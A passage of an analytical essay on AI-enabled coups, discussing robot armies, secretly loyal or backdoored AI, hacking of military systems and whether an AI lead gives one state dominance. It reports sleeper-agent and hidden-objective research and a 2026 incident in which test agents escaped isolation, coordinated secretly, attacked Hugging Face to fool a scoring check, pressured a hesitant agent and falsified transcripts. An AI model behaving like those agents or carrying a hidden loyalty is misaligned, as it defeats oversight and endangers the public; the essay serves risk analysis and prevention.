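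It's hard to know how much of this refusal came from conscience and how much from calculation. By the evening of 20 August, a commando could reasonably expect the plotters to lose. Participants later gave conflicting accounts of who had refused and what orders they had received, and after the coup collapsed everyone had a reason to claim he had opposed it. Whatever the commandos' motives, the heads of the army and the KGB could not storm one building in their own capital without the consent of the people they commanded. The head of the KGB would not have needed that consent if the commandos had been robots that obeyed him.

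### Twenty units and one order

If a plotter needs 20 units to obey an order, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Replacing the people in those units with machines that can't refuse would remove this obstacle.

Now suppose that robots replace the soldiers and that all 20 units run the same AI model, which has a 90% chance of obeying. A single decision now determines what every unit does, so the order succeeds 90% of the time, and all 20 units refuse together the other 10%. An average of 18 units obey in both cases, but soldiers' refusals are spread across attempts, so one or two units will probably refuse in any given attempt.

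Few coups need every unit to obey. The table shows the chance that enough of the 20 units obey if each decides independently, first for an obedient army and then for a reluctant one.

| Units needed, out of 20 | Each unit has a 90% chance of obeying | Each unit has a 20% chance of obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | almost 0% |
| 17 | 87% | almost 0% |
| 15 | 99% | almost 0% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.3% |
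| 5 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 93% |

With a shared model, the chance would be 90% in every row of the middle column and 20% in every row of the last one. Shared software therefore lowers the plotter's chance if the army is obedient and 15 units are enough, from 99% with soldiers to 90% with robots. It helps him most when the army is reluctant and he needs a large part of it, which is roughly the position of a plotter in a mature democracy. If he needs ten units and each has a 20% chance of obeying, robots raise his chance from 0.3% to 20%.

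In the bottom row, where two units are enough and the others stand aside, even a very reluctant army gives the plotter a 93% chance of success. Refusal is also less effective when a leader can keep asking until someone agrees. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as an example of officials refusing an order they considered unethical. President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused, but the next official in line carried out the order.

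The calculation assumes that soldiers decide independently. If Singh is right, they don't, because officers watch each other, and soldiers can therefore obey or refuse in large groups. This means 12% is probably too low for a coup that looks likely to succeed. But soldiers form their expectations about who will win during the coup, and a speech from the top of a tank can change them. A model's disposition to obey, by contrast, comes mostly from its training, which happens long before anyone gives the order.

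Even if every robot ran a copy of the same model, a few could refuse while the rest obeyed, because each would see different surroundings and might receive a differently worded order. Using several models would restore some independence between the robots' decisions. If five models each controlled four of the 20 units and the plotter needed them all, his chance of success would be 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Testing may matter more than any of these percentages. A plotter who asks 20 colonels for support risks having one of them report him. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it. With a private copy of the model, a plotter could test thousands of wordings of the order and go ahead only if the model obeyed one. The 90% would then be close to 100% before the coup began. The army's own inspectors could run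 the same tests to see whether the model refuses, provided they have access to it and think of the right orders.

### If other soldiers already stand aside

Robots may well change less than this suggests. If ten soldiers were enough in Ghana, a shortage of willing soldiers was hardly the main obstacle there. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* quotes a passage according to which plotters who have coordinated well enough in advance can take power simply by announcing that they are in charge, without visibly moving any troops. Robots would add nothing to such a coup. The plotters need everyone else to stay passive, and a drone fleet doesn't obviously ensure that.

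Davidson and colleagues list reasons why other forces don't intervene, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation, apparent popular support, confusion and inertia. They answer the objection by arguing that military AI could also produce this passivity. Armed drones over the barracks would make resistance look more dangerous and more likely to fail. In the earlier example, an officer who disliked the plotters would change sides if the sight of the drones raised his *p* from 0.3 to 0.7. Plotters might also be able to disable military machines that they couldn't command.

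In another of their scenarios, plotters directly manipulate Singh's coordination game. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser for strategic questions, and a few plotters hack into it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. This would be much more powerful than the captured radio station, because each officer would hear the false news from a source he normally trusts.

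Davidson also told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with only 10% of the machines secretly loyal to him if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A military might well instruct its robots to stay out of domestic politics, which would be a sensible safeguard in normal times but would help whoever moved first in a coup.

A recent mutiny in Niger failed after other forces fought back. On the night of 28–29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the airport and the national television station in the capital, Niamey. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) puts their number in the hundreds, citing state media. The mutineers took the television station off the air for a little over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026). The presidential guard counter-attacked with help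 from Russian troops and recaptured the main air base that evening. The Russian troops used drones, but it isn't clear how much these contributed. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added the attempt to their data on coups, though it isn't clear whether all the mutineers wanted to overthrow the government.

Foreign troops helped defeat the rebels in both Niger and Gabon. They took orders from another government, so they had less reason than local officers to wait and see who was winning. Robots could be just as unaffected by the mood of the local army, which supports the claim that they would be more useful in a coup than the same number of soldiers. But in both cases the foreign troops fought for the ruler already in office, and a robot force might do the same.

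How much robots would help a plotter depends on the country and on how far it has automated its army. Where officers are used to coups and tend to join the likely winner, he may need only a few dozen people, and robots would save him from having to recruit them. In a mature democracy he would face thousands of soldiers who expect each other to resist. He could seize the parliament there with a small robot force, but he would then have to frighten, deceive or defeat most of a human army. His task would be much easier if machines had already replaced most of those soldiers, because he would then only have to control the machines or keep them switched off.

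## Four ways to gain control of an automated army

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways a plotter could make military machines obey him once they have replaced most of an army's soldiers. A ruler could openly have the machines built to follow his orders, or someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into their software. An attacker could hack into machines that other people command. A small group could also secretly build its own force, which is the only method that doesn't require the army to be automated already.

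Davidson and colleagues assume far more capable AI than anyone has today, so experiments on current systems can show whether some of the things a coup would need exist, but not whether one would work.

### Orders that outrank the law

The simplest route relies on singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one person or a small group above the law or the institution. A head of state could take this route in public. A senior general could try it too, but a head of state has a better excuse because he is often already the formal commander of the armed forces.

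Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that buys robots in a hurry as tensions rise with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

The takeover might be gradual, without a day of tanks and radio announcements. In Filan's AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that such a president would probably use no more force than he needed, so that people kept seeing him as legitimate. He would ignore one limit on his power after another, send the robots to clear protests, and dismiss or jail officials who refused to cooperate.

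A small group could use military robots to seize power only if the robots can act without human operators, who could refuse, and there are enough robots to deter everyone else. But nobody has to design them for a coup. Davidson and colleagues think militaries are more likely to deploy robots whose training never covered coups. These might obey an order to surround the parliament, and it could be hard to know in advance whether they would.

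This mistake is easy to make because militaries currently design their AI to follow instructions and make human operators responsible for checking that an attack is legal. If robots replace the operators and militaries don't add another check, the robots will follow orders to attack whether or not the attack is legal.

It would be hard to build the check into the robots themselves. A robot ordered to clear a square may be unable to verify whether the president has lawfully dissolved parliament, and its commanders can give it false information. In a real constitutional crisis, even judges may disagree about who is in charge. A robot trained to follow the letter of the law might also act on a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson told Filan that a robot army loyal to the president would clearly violate the intent of the US Constitution, but that he could not be confident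 the text rules one out.

People are most likely to notice this plan when the military writes the software requirements and decides whose orders prevail, because engineers, procurement officials and legislators may see the requirements. However, the head of state doesn't need to keep the plan secret, because he can describe it as ordinary civilian control of the military. Anyone who objects then has to argue that a legal arrangement might be abused later.

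### Loyalties hidden by the developer

The head of an AI company can't claim to be commander-in-chief, so he would need the army's AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. A secret loyalty is one deliberately built into an AI system that appears to serve someone else. Davidson and colleagues think executives at frontier AI projects are the most likely to try this. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign power with agents inside the company could also try.

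The plot would start long before any army was involved. The executive replaces most of his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, which he can defend as a way to save money and work faster. He then tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on when it helps build the one after it. Eventually defence contractors use the company's systems to design military software, because no competitor's are as good, and the systems build the same loyalty into the weapons. The weapons work normally until the executive tells them to stage a coup.

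For this to work, his company must be so far ahead that the military depends on it, and few people inside the company can still be watching how it develops its models. The loyalty must also survive every step from the company's laboratory to the battlefield, which Davidson told Filan might be impossible. Davidson doesn't expect a company's general-purpose model to control drones directly. An automated military would use hundreds of specialised AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, and the company's model would have to design them so that its master could take control of them all. Contractors might have people or other AI systems review the designs, and militaries already look for sabotage by foreign spies.

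The plot is easiest to discover at the beginning, inside the company. Employees or other AI models might detect the first attempt, and training leaves records. Even years later, someone could expose the plot by running a new kind of test on an old copy of the model. By the time an army inspects the finished robot, secretly loyal systems may have spent years preparing to pass the inspection.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed that an AI model can hide harmful behaviour. Their "sleeper agents" were language models that behaved normally except under particular conditions, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Davidson and colleagues cite this work as a proof of concept, but they distinguish a loyalty from a few abnormal responses chosen in advance. A secretly loyal system would have to work out in unfamiliar situations what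 would help its master, and when to do nothing. In April 2025 they judged that the deception trained into AI so far was basic and easy to discover, and that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult.

Audits have had some success at finding hidden aims. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues, also largely at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams, which could study the model's internal workings and training data, succeeded. The fourth could only put questions to the model, as a customer would, and failed. An army that buys robots from a secretive supplier could easily be in the fourth team's position. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it comes from a single model, and a plotter with better AI than his auditors would be much harder to catch.

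### Hacking weapons already in service

Hackers could take control of even a loyal, well-designed robot army. They would need far better hacking tools than the defenders have, so the most likely attackers are officials with access to a restricted government system, executives at a leading AI project, or a foreign state.

Davidson and colleagues imagine a president whose legislature opposes his plans. Only he and a small group of officials are allowed to use the most advanced hacking AI. They use it to break into many kinds of military robot, disable some, and impose martial law with the rest. They have to attack many systems at once, because everyone else would be on guard once the first robots turned on their owners.

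The attackers are most likely to be detected while they are preparing. They have to explore many networks and keep their access to all of them without setting off an alarm. Once the robots start moving, everyone will know, but the defenders may have only minutes to respond.

AI has become much better at attacking computer networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The exercise has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take human experts 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the model was the first to finish the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version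 finished it in 6 of 10 attempts about a month later. That version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated industrial control system, which no model had beaten before.

These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The institute is now building tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

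Shared software could make robots obey or refuse together, but it could also let attackers capture them together. Suppose an army has five separate networks, each as easy to take over as AISI's simulated company, and the attackers get one try at each. With a 60% chance of success per try, they would capture all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If all five networks shared a flaw that let one successful attack open them all, the chance would be 60%. Davidson and colleagues worry that a single AI project could end up designing most military systems and, in a rush, reuse the same software.

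### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real networks without any human telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models by running tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and the internet. Many of them received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

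The agents had no political aim. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). None of this improved their scores, because they were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

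How the agents organised themselves is more relevant to a coup than the break-in. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, describes at least one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but its refusal didn't stop the others. If military robots trusted each other's messages this readily, an attacker who captured a few might be able to direct many more.

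Still, capturing an army would be much harder than a break-in like this. Hugging Face runs a public platform, and the agents got in partly by using login details already exposed on the internet. Armies can keep their most important networks off the internet, and they expect foreign states to attack them. A plotter would also have to do much more than copy files and run programs. He would need to make weapons accept his orders and stop the real commanders from cancelling them, in many places at once, while soldiers nearby could remove the batteries or open fire. Neither AISI's tests nor the Hugging Face incident involved a weapon.

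The incident does show how a company can overlook a plot among its own machines. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

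The investigation that followed also suggests what an outside audit could find in 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They collected about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and could work out how the agents had coordinated and why many had joined the attack. But the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, and some activity was missing from the data. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

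An audit for secret loyalties would be harder than METR's investigation, which examined a known attack. A secretly loyal system might do nothing suspicious until the day of the coup, so auditors would have no incident to start from. They would have to look for the loyalty in the model or its training, which METR's investigation mostly didn't cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether agents colluded. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

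The investigators' independence is another problem. OpenAI let them in voluntarily and could remove confidential information from their report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders. An executive who was hiding something could refuse to let investigators in.

### Building a force in secret

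The last way is to build a rival army. According to Davidson and colleagues, building a private army is impractical today because it takes many people and a long time, and somebody would notice. AI might remove both obstacles by designing weapons quickly and running factories without human workers.

A head of state or a general could misuse defence contracts to equip a personal guard. People would be most likely to notice this in the budget, or when a unit received weapons it didn't need for its official duties. Davidson and colleagues point out that some defence projects, such as those of the US Defense Innovation Unit, get less scrutiny than normal procurement.

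The head of an AI company would probably prepare to seize power mostly in the open. Davidson and colleagues describe a company that automates its own research, makes trillions of dollars, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up this monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that can attack important officials. Davidson and colleagues consider this more plausible than a company making weapons secretly from the start. The government would see the factories for years, but might not realise what they were for until production changed.

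The table gives rough estimates of how much there would be to hide, assuming that every drone has four motors, carries 1 kg of explosives and uses a 0.1 kilowatt-hour battery.

| | 10,000 drones | 10 million drones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build at Ukraine's 2024 rate of two million a year | Under 2 days | 5 years |
| Motors | 40,000 | 40 million |
| Explosives | 10 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Electricity to charge each drone once | 1 megawatt-hour | 1,000 megawatt-hours |

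Ten million drones would be almost impossible to build secretly, because making that many would take years even at Ukraine's wartime production rate in 2024. Ten thousand, enough to threaten a parliament, would be easier to build secretly, because an electronics company could buy the 40,000 small motors it would need without arousing suspicion.

Explosives would be much harder to explain. Governments license and track them, and a company that makes household robots has no good reason to buy ten tonnes. A general could take them from army stocks, which makes the secret route easier for him than for an executive. Testing the weapons would also attract attention, because it requires repeated explosions.

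Electricity use would reveal very little. A large data centre that draws one gigawatt uses enough electricity in an hour to charge all ten million drones once. Making the parts would take far more energy than charging the batteries, but a company with many factories and data centres would already use an enormous amount of electricity. Inspectors would learn more from what went in and out of the factories.

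Staff are probably the biggest obstacle at present, because engineers, drivers and technicians can all talk to a journalist. To do without them, the group would have to automate everything from design to repair, which is far beyond current technology.

The speed of the design work is also uncertain. Davidson and colleagues argue that one AI project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Because AI can work around the clock, they treat their estimate of one million to ten billion AI copies in 2030 as equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion workers. About 20 million people now work in research and development worldwide, so the project would have between a quarter as many researchers as the whole world and 2,500 times as many. At the low end, its advantage would be far too small to support the claim, even though only a fraction of the 20 million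 work on weapons. Even with unlimited researchers, the project would have to build prototypes and find out how they fail.

### Why exclusive access matters

All four plans become easier under exclusive access, when only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. A president could ask these systems how to overcome political opposition to deploying loyal robots, and which robots would join a coup. An executive could insert a secret loyalty into the robots without help from human engineers, and auditors with weaker AI might be unable to find it. Hackers could discover flaws faster than defenders could fix them. People building a secret army could design its weapons without hiring anyone who might report them.

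Some of this inequality already exists. AI companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that this could let a company accumulate power undetected. They found little sign of rules for this use. But many employees can still use the newest models because they need them for research. Davidson and colleagues expect that group to shrink if AI takes over the research and leaders restrict access in the name of security.

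It is harder to say whether one project could stay far ahead of the others. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model rises by a factor of 2.5 each year, which drives out smaller competitors. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, so others can often catch up within a year or two. A lead of that length might be enough to pull far ahead if AI started to improve itself. This has never happened, but Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after AI research is fully automated would bring as much progress as three recent years, which would give a company with a four-month lead an enormous advantage.

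The release of Mythos Preview is a small test of how long one company's lead in AI hacking lasts. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous to release it to the general public. Within about a month, OpenAI had GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. The newer Mythos model did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's May tests, so Anthropic may have kept some lead. Any such lead was far smaller than one company would need to overpower every defender in a country.

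### Objections to the coup report

An AI that can seize a country for someone might keep control of it instead. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a version of this concern to Davidson. An executive who makes a secretly loyal AI has proved that AI can hide its real aims, so he should worry that it is hiding some from him. Even if he is 95% sure of its loyalty, he is taking a 5% risk of handing the world to a machine, even though he already has a comfortable life.

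Davidson told Filan that an AI's ability to deceive doesn't mean it wants to deceive its maker, and that the company could teach it to pass outsiders' tests while keeping more sophisticated tests for itself. He also expects deliberate secret loyalties to become possible before AI can hide aims of its own, because a large team of AI researchers could plan the deception carefully in advance, while an AI acting alone would have to get it right the first time. He added that a company already selling the model to everyone would have accepted most of the risk.

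Filan replied that a plotter would have to spread his AI further and faster than he otherwise would, especially in the military, which would add to the danger. Davidson agreed that this might make a worried executive hesitate, but argued that a leader who wrongly trusted his AI could still stage the coup, even if he lost power to it afterwards. This answers the objection to forecasting a coup, but not to forecasting that the group would go on to rule. A plotter would also struggle to supervise his machines, because most of the people who could help him would oppose the plot.

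Another objection is that other people will also have powerful AI and can use it to stop the plot. Davidson replies that they may not be able to install it on the army's robots, because only the government can do that. An opposition party with an equally good AI could get excellent advice and still face an army that obeys the president. This reply is convincing when the plotter is a head of state. A company chief would need either a large technical lead or AI whose secret loyalty to him goes undetected.

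A coup by an AI company also has little historical precedent. Davidson told Filan that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to overthrow its own government. He explained that manufacturers depend on soldiers to operate the weapons, and that several competing companies would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, but companies would still have to conspire unless one of them supplied most of the army's AI, which governments can avoid.

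Davidson considers building a secret army the most speculative way for a president to use exclusive access, because it relies on what he calls "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence. He finds it much easier to imagine a president demanding that military robots obey him. The evidence supports that ranking, since militaries already build AI to follow orders, whereas the hidden routes all depend on abilities nobody has demonstrated.

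When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might need two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a president or a company might try. The estimate covers only the seizure of the United States, not whether the people who seized it could then dominate other countries.

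## Whether a lead in AI would bring superiority over other states

A small group that seized power in the United States would control its armed forces, its nuclear weapons and most of the world's leading AI companies. Russia and China would still have their own nuclear weapons, and they would have no reason to obey. To stop their AI research by force, the new rulers would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and experts disagree about whether AI could give any country such an advantage.

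Bostrom's phrase "complete world domination" is hard to apply to real cases. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical test. A country passes if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, could keep developing its own, and might plausibly choose to do so. The last condition rules out, for example, a democracy whose only route to dominance is a germ weapon that would kill 99% of humanity. The test suits this scenario because it already includes the forced halt.

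Military superiority has often failed to bring control. In a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to achieve its aims. These wars show that people who resist are hard to govern. They are weaker evidence about a group that only wants to close foreign laboratories, and the United States did topple the Iraqi government within weeks in 2003. Mateusz also assumes that the stronger side wants to win by morally acceptable means, but people who had just staged a coup might not care about that.

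Those who think a decisive advantage is possible expect a small lead in AI to grow. AI could speed up its own development, design new weapons or make the leader's economy grow much faster than everyone else's.

### AI that does AI research

If AI systems took over AI research, each improvement would give the company better researchers, who could make the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each step takes more work than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past trends that the feedback could outweigh these diminishing returns.

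When AIs do AI research, progress speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a company makes its AI software twice as efficient in four months, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes the next one in three months (4 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the one after that in a little over two. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the next one takes six months and the one after that nine.

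Davidson and colleagues give a 40% chance to a very fast version of this, in which only the software improves and three years of progress happen in four months. They compare the gain to the difference between GPT-2, a 2019 model, and ChatGPT. Forethought's later paper *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a chance of about 60% that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. Davidson worked on all these estimates, so they aren't independent.

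MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that more chips and better training methods together have been equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute each year, or thirtyfold if improvements made after the main training run are included. At the lower rate, three years of progress amounts to a thousandfold increase. To match that in four months without more chips, AI researchers would need to make their software 1,000 times more efficient, and it is unclear whether that much improvement is possible. They would also have to test their ideas on a limited supply of chips.

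Measurements from 2026 show AI progress speeding up, but they can't show that automated research is the cause. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and in May it warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours. Companies were also buying far more chips during these years, which could explain much of the acceleration.

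There is little good evidence on how far companies have automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing data, including benchmark results, are not enough to measure or forecast this. Nearly all the useful information comes from companies that choose to publish it, and the first transparency laws don't require them to disclose the relevant figures. Other governments could therefore fail to notice that a company was close to full automation, or wrongly believe that it was.

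Pruet, Makanju and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI was not yet changing the foundations of national power, either because the models were too weak or because nobody had found the right way to use them. Their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, drew partly on interviews with senior security officials, none of whom was confident about predicting what would come next.

### Weapons designed by AI

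MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the last century at ten times its real speed, with only about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. If one country went through such a decade while its rivals developed at the normal pace, the rivals would end up fighting against weapons they barely understood.

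But they don't expect every field to speed up equally. Progress would be fastest where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time. Hacking tools would therefore improve faster than missiles, because engineers can test attack software thousands of times in an afternoon, but have to build and fire several interceptors to learn whether a new design works.

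pimpale argues that the first dangerous inventions would probably be things people already expect within 20 to 50 years, such as better drone swarms, because these are easier to develop than anything truly unknown. The novelist H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. If pimpale is right, rival states can start preparing for the likeliest weapons now.

Some weapons, such as a hidden flaw in a missile's control software, work only as long as the victim doesn't know about them. The group could not threaten others with these, as a country can with nuclear weapons, because revealing them would make them useless. It could also never fully test them against the real target, so it would find out whether they worked only when it attacked, possibly against a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

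### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The third route could in principle be peaceful. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Its main argument is that growth might keep accelerating once AI can do most work.

Two economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. If an economy grows faster as it gets larger, the leader pulls further ahead. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The smaller economy needs four years for its next doubling. The larger one is a doubling ahead, so its next three doublings take two years, one year and six months. After three and a half years it has grown eightfold while the smaller one hasn't yet doubled, and a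 lead of two to one has become more than eight to one.

A simpler example uses constant growth rates. A country that produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, produces one third as much as the rest of the world combined. To reach 90%, it has to produce nine times as much as the rest, so the ratio of its output to theirs has to grow by a factor of 27. If the country grows 30% a year and the rest grow 3%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03 each year, so reaching 90% takes about 14 years. The table shows how much this time depends on the growth rates.

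| Growth of the leading country | Growth of the rest of the world | Years until the leader has 90% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 3% | 91 |
| 30% | 3% | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 41 |
| 30% | 30% | never |
| 100% | 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 3% | 5 |

The 3% is close to the world economy's growth rate since 1900. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles every two to three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that nobody should be confident of it, because regulation and shortages of physical inputs might hold it back. The first row of the table uses a much lower estimate, from a model by the think tank RAND, that AI agents could raise an economy's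 growth rate by 3.8 percentage points. At that rate the leader would need most of a century.

The example also leaves out trade and natural resources. In the 14-year case, the leader's economy becomes about 41 times larger. It would need far more energy, metal and factory space, unless most of the growth came from software and services. The leader would have to import much of the raw material, and it already depends on other countries for important parts. American AI companies, for instance, get most of their advanced chips from Taiwan. Other countries could refuse to sell, although the prices a booming economy could pay would probably tempt some of them.

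The greatest weakness of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is its assumption that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% and does nothing. The paper leaves out military intervention, but takes seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. It concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world but would have to try hard, which presumably means guarding its technology, and rivals would notice that. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy replies that spying and copying happen at human speed, so rivals might fall behind even if they stole everything they could. He thinks even a small country could pull ahead with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

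Rivals would have several years to decide whether to act. A group that needed 14 years of growth to dominate the world would have to hold power at home throughout that time. Even with 90% of world output, it could still lose its largest cities to a country with 1% of world output and a few working missiles.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to retaliate. A state has a strong reason not to launch a surprise attack if its target could still destroy its cities afterward. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI could overcome this deterrent. They argue that a decisive advantage would require reducing the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would depend on meeting many demanding technical conditions at once.

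*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would benefit the attacker. Let *π* be the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of making the attack. The attacker benefits only if victory is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000, victory has to be worth about 1,002 when the chance of success is 50%, 112 when it is 90% and only 11 when it is 99%. A new sensor that raised *π* from 90% to 99% could therefore make a first strike much more attractive, even though the attacker would still face a 1% chance of retaliation.

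The same paper assumes that retaliation plays no such role in a race to build human-level AI, because the first country to succeed would dominate the others in every field. But a country that lost the race would still have its missiles, and the assumption leaves out the hardest step, which is destroying them.

To destroy another state's nuclear missiles, an attacker would first have to find them. Russia and China make this difficult by putting some of theirs on trucks and others on submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make such missiles much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons might strike them and their command systems very quickly. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes proposals to hunt submarines with networks of drones above, on and under the water. It also explains that an attacker would need to find and track all of a country's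 mobile launchers, with information fresh enough to aim at them.

The table shows the chance of destroying every launcher if the attacker has the same chance against each and the results are independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 launchers | All of 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

One submarine that an attacker misses can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. But the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. A breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once, and an attacker who wrongly believed it had such a breakthrough could miss them all.

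Such a breakthrough may be more likely than the long service lives of submarines suggest. As an illustration rather than a prediction, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. Better sensors would still have to cover whole oceans. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that the first Columbia-class submarine takes about 11 years to build, and that it is doubtful existing systems could be modified to protect them from every weakness AI might find.

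Missile defence has a similar problem. A defence that stopped 95% of 100 incoming warheads would still let five through. A state could combine the two methods by destroying most of its enemy's launchers on the ground and shooting down the missiles fired from the rest. This is probably the most plausible way to avoid retaliation, but both systems are very difficult to develop and would have to work at the same time. The enemy could also respond to early signs of either one by building more missiles and decoys.

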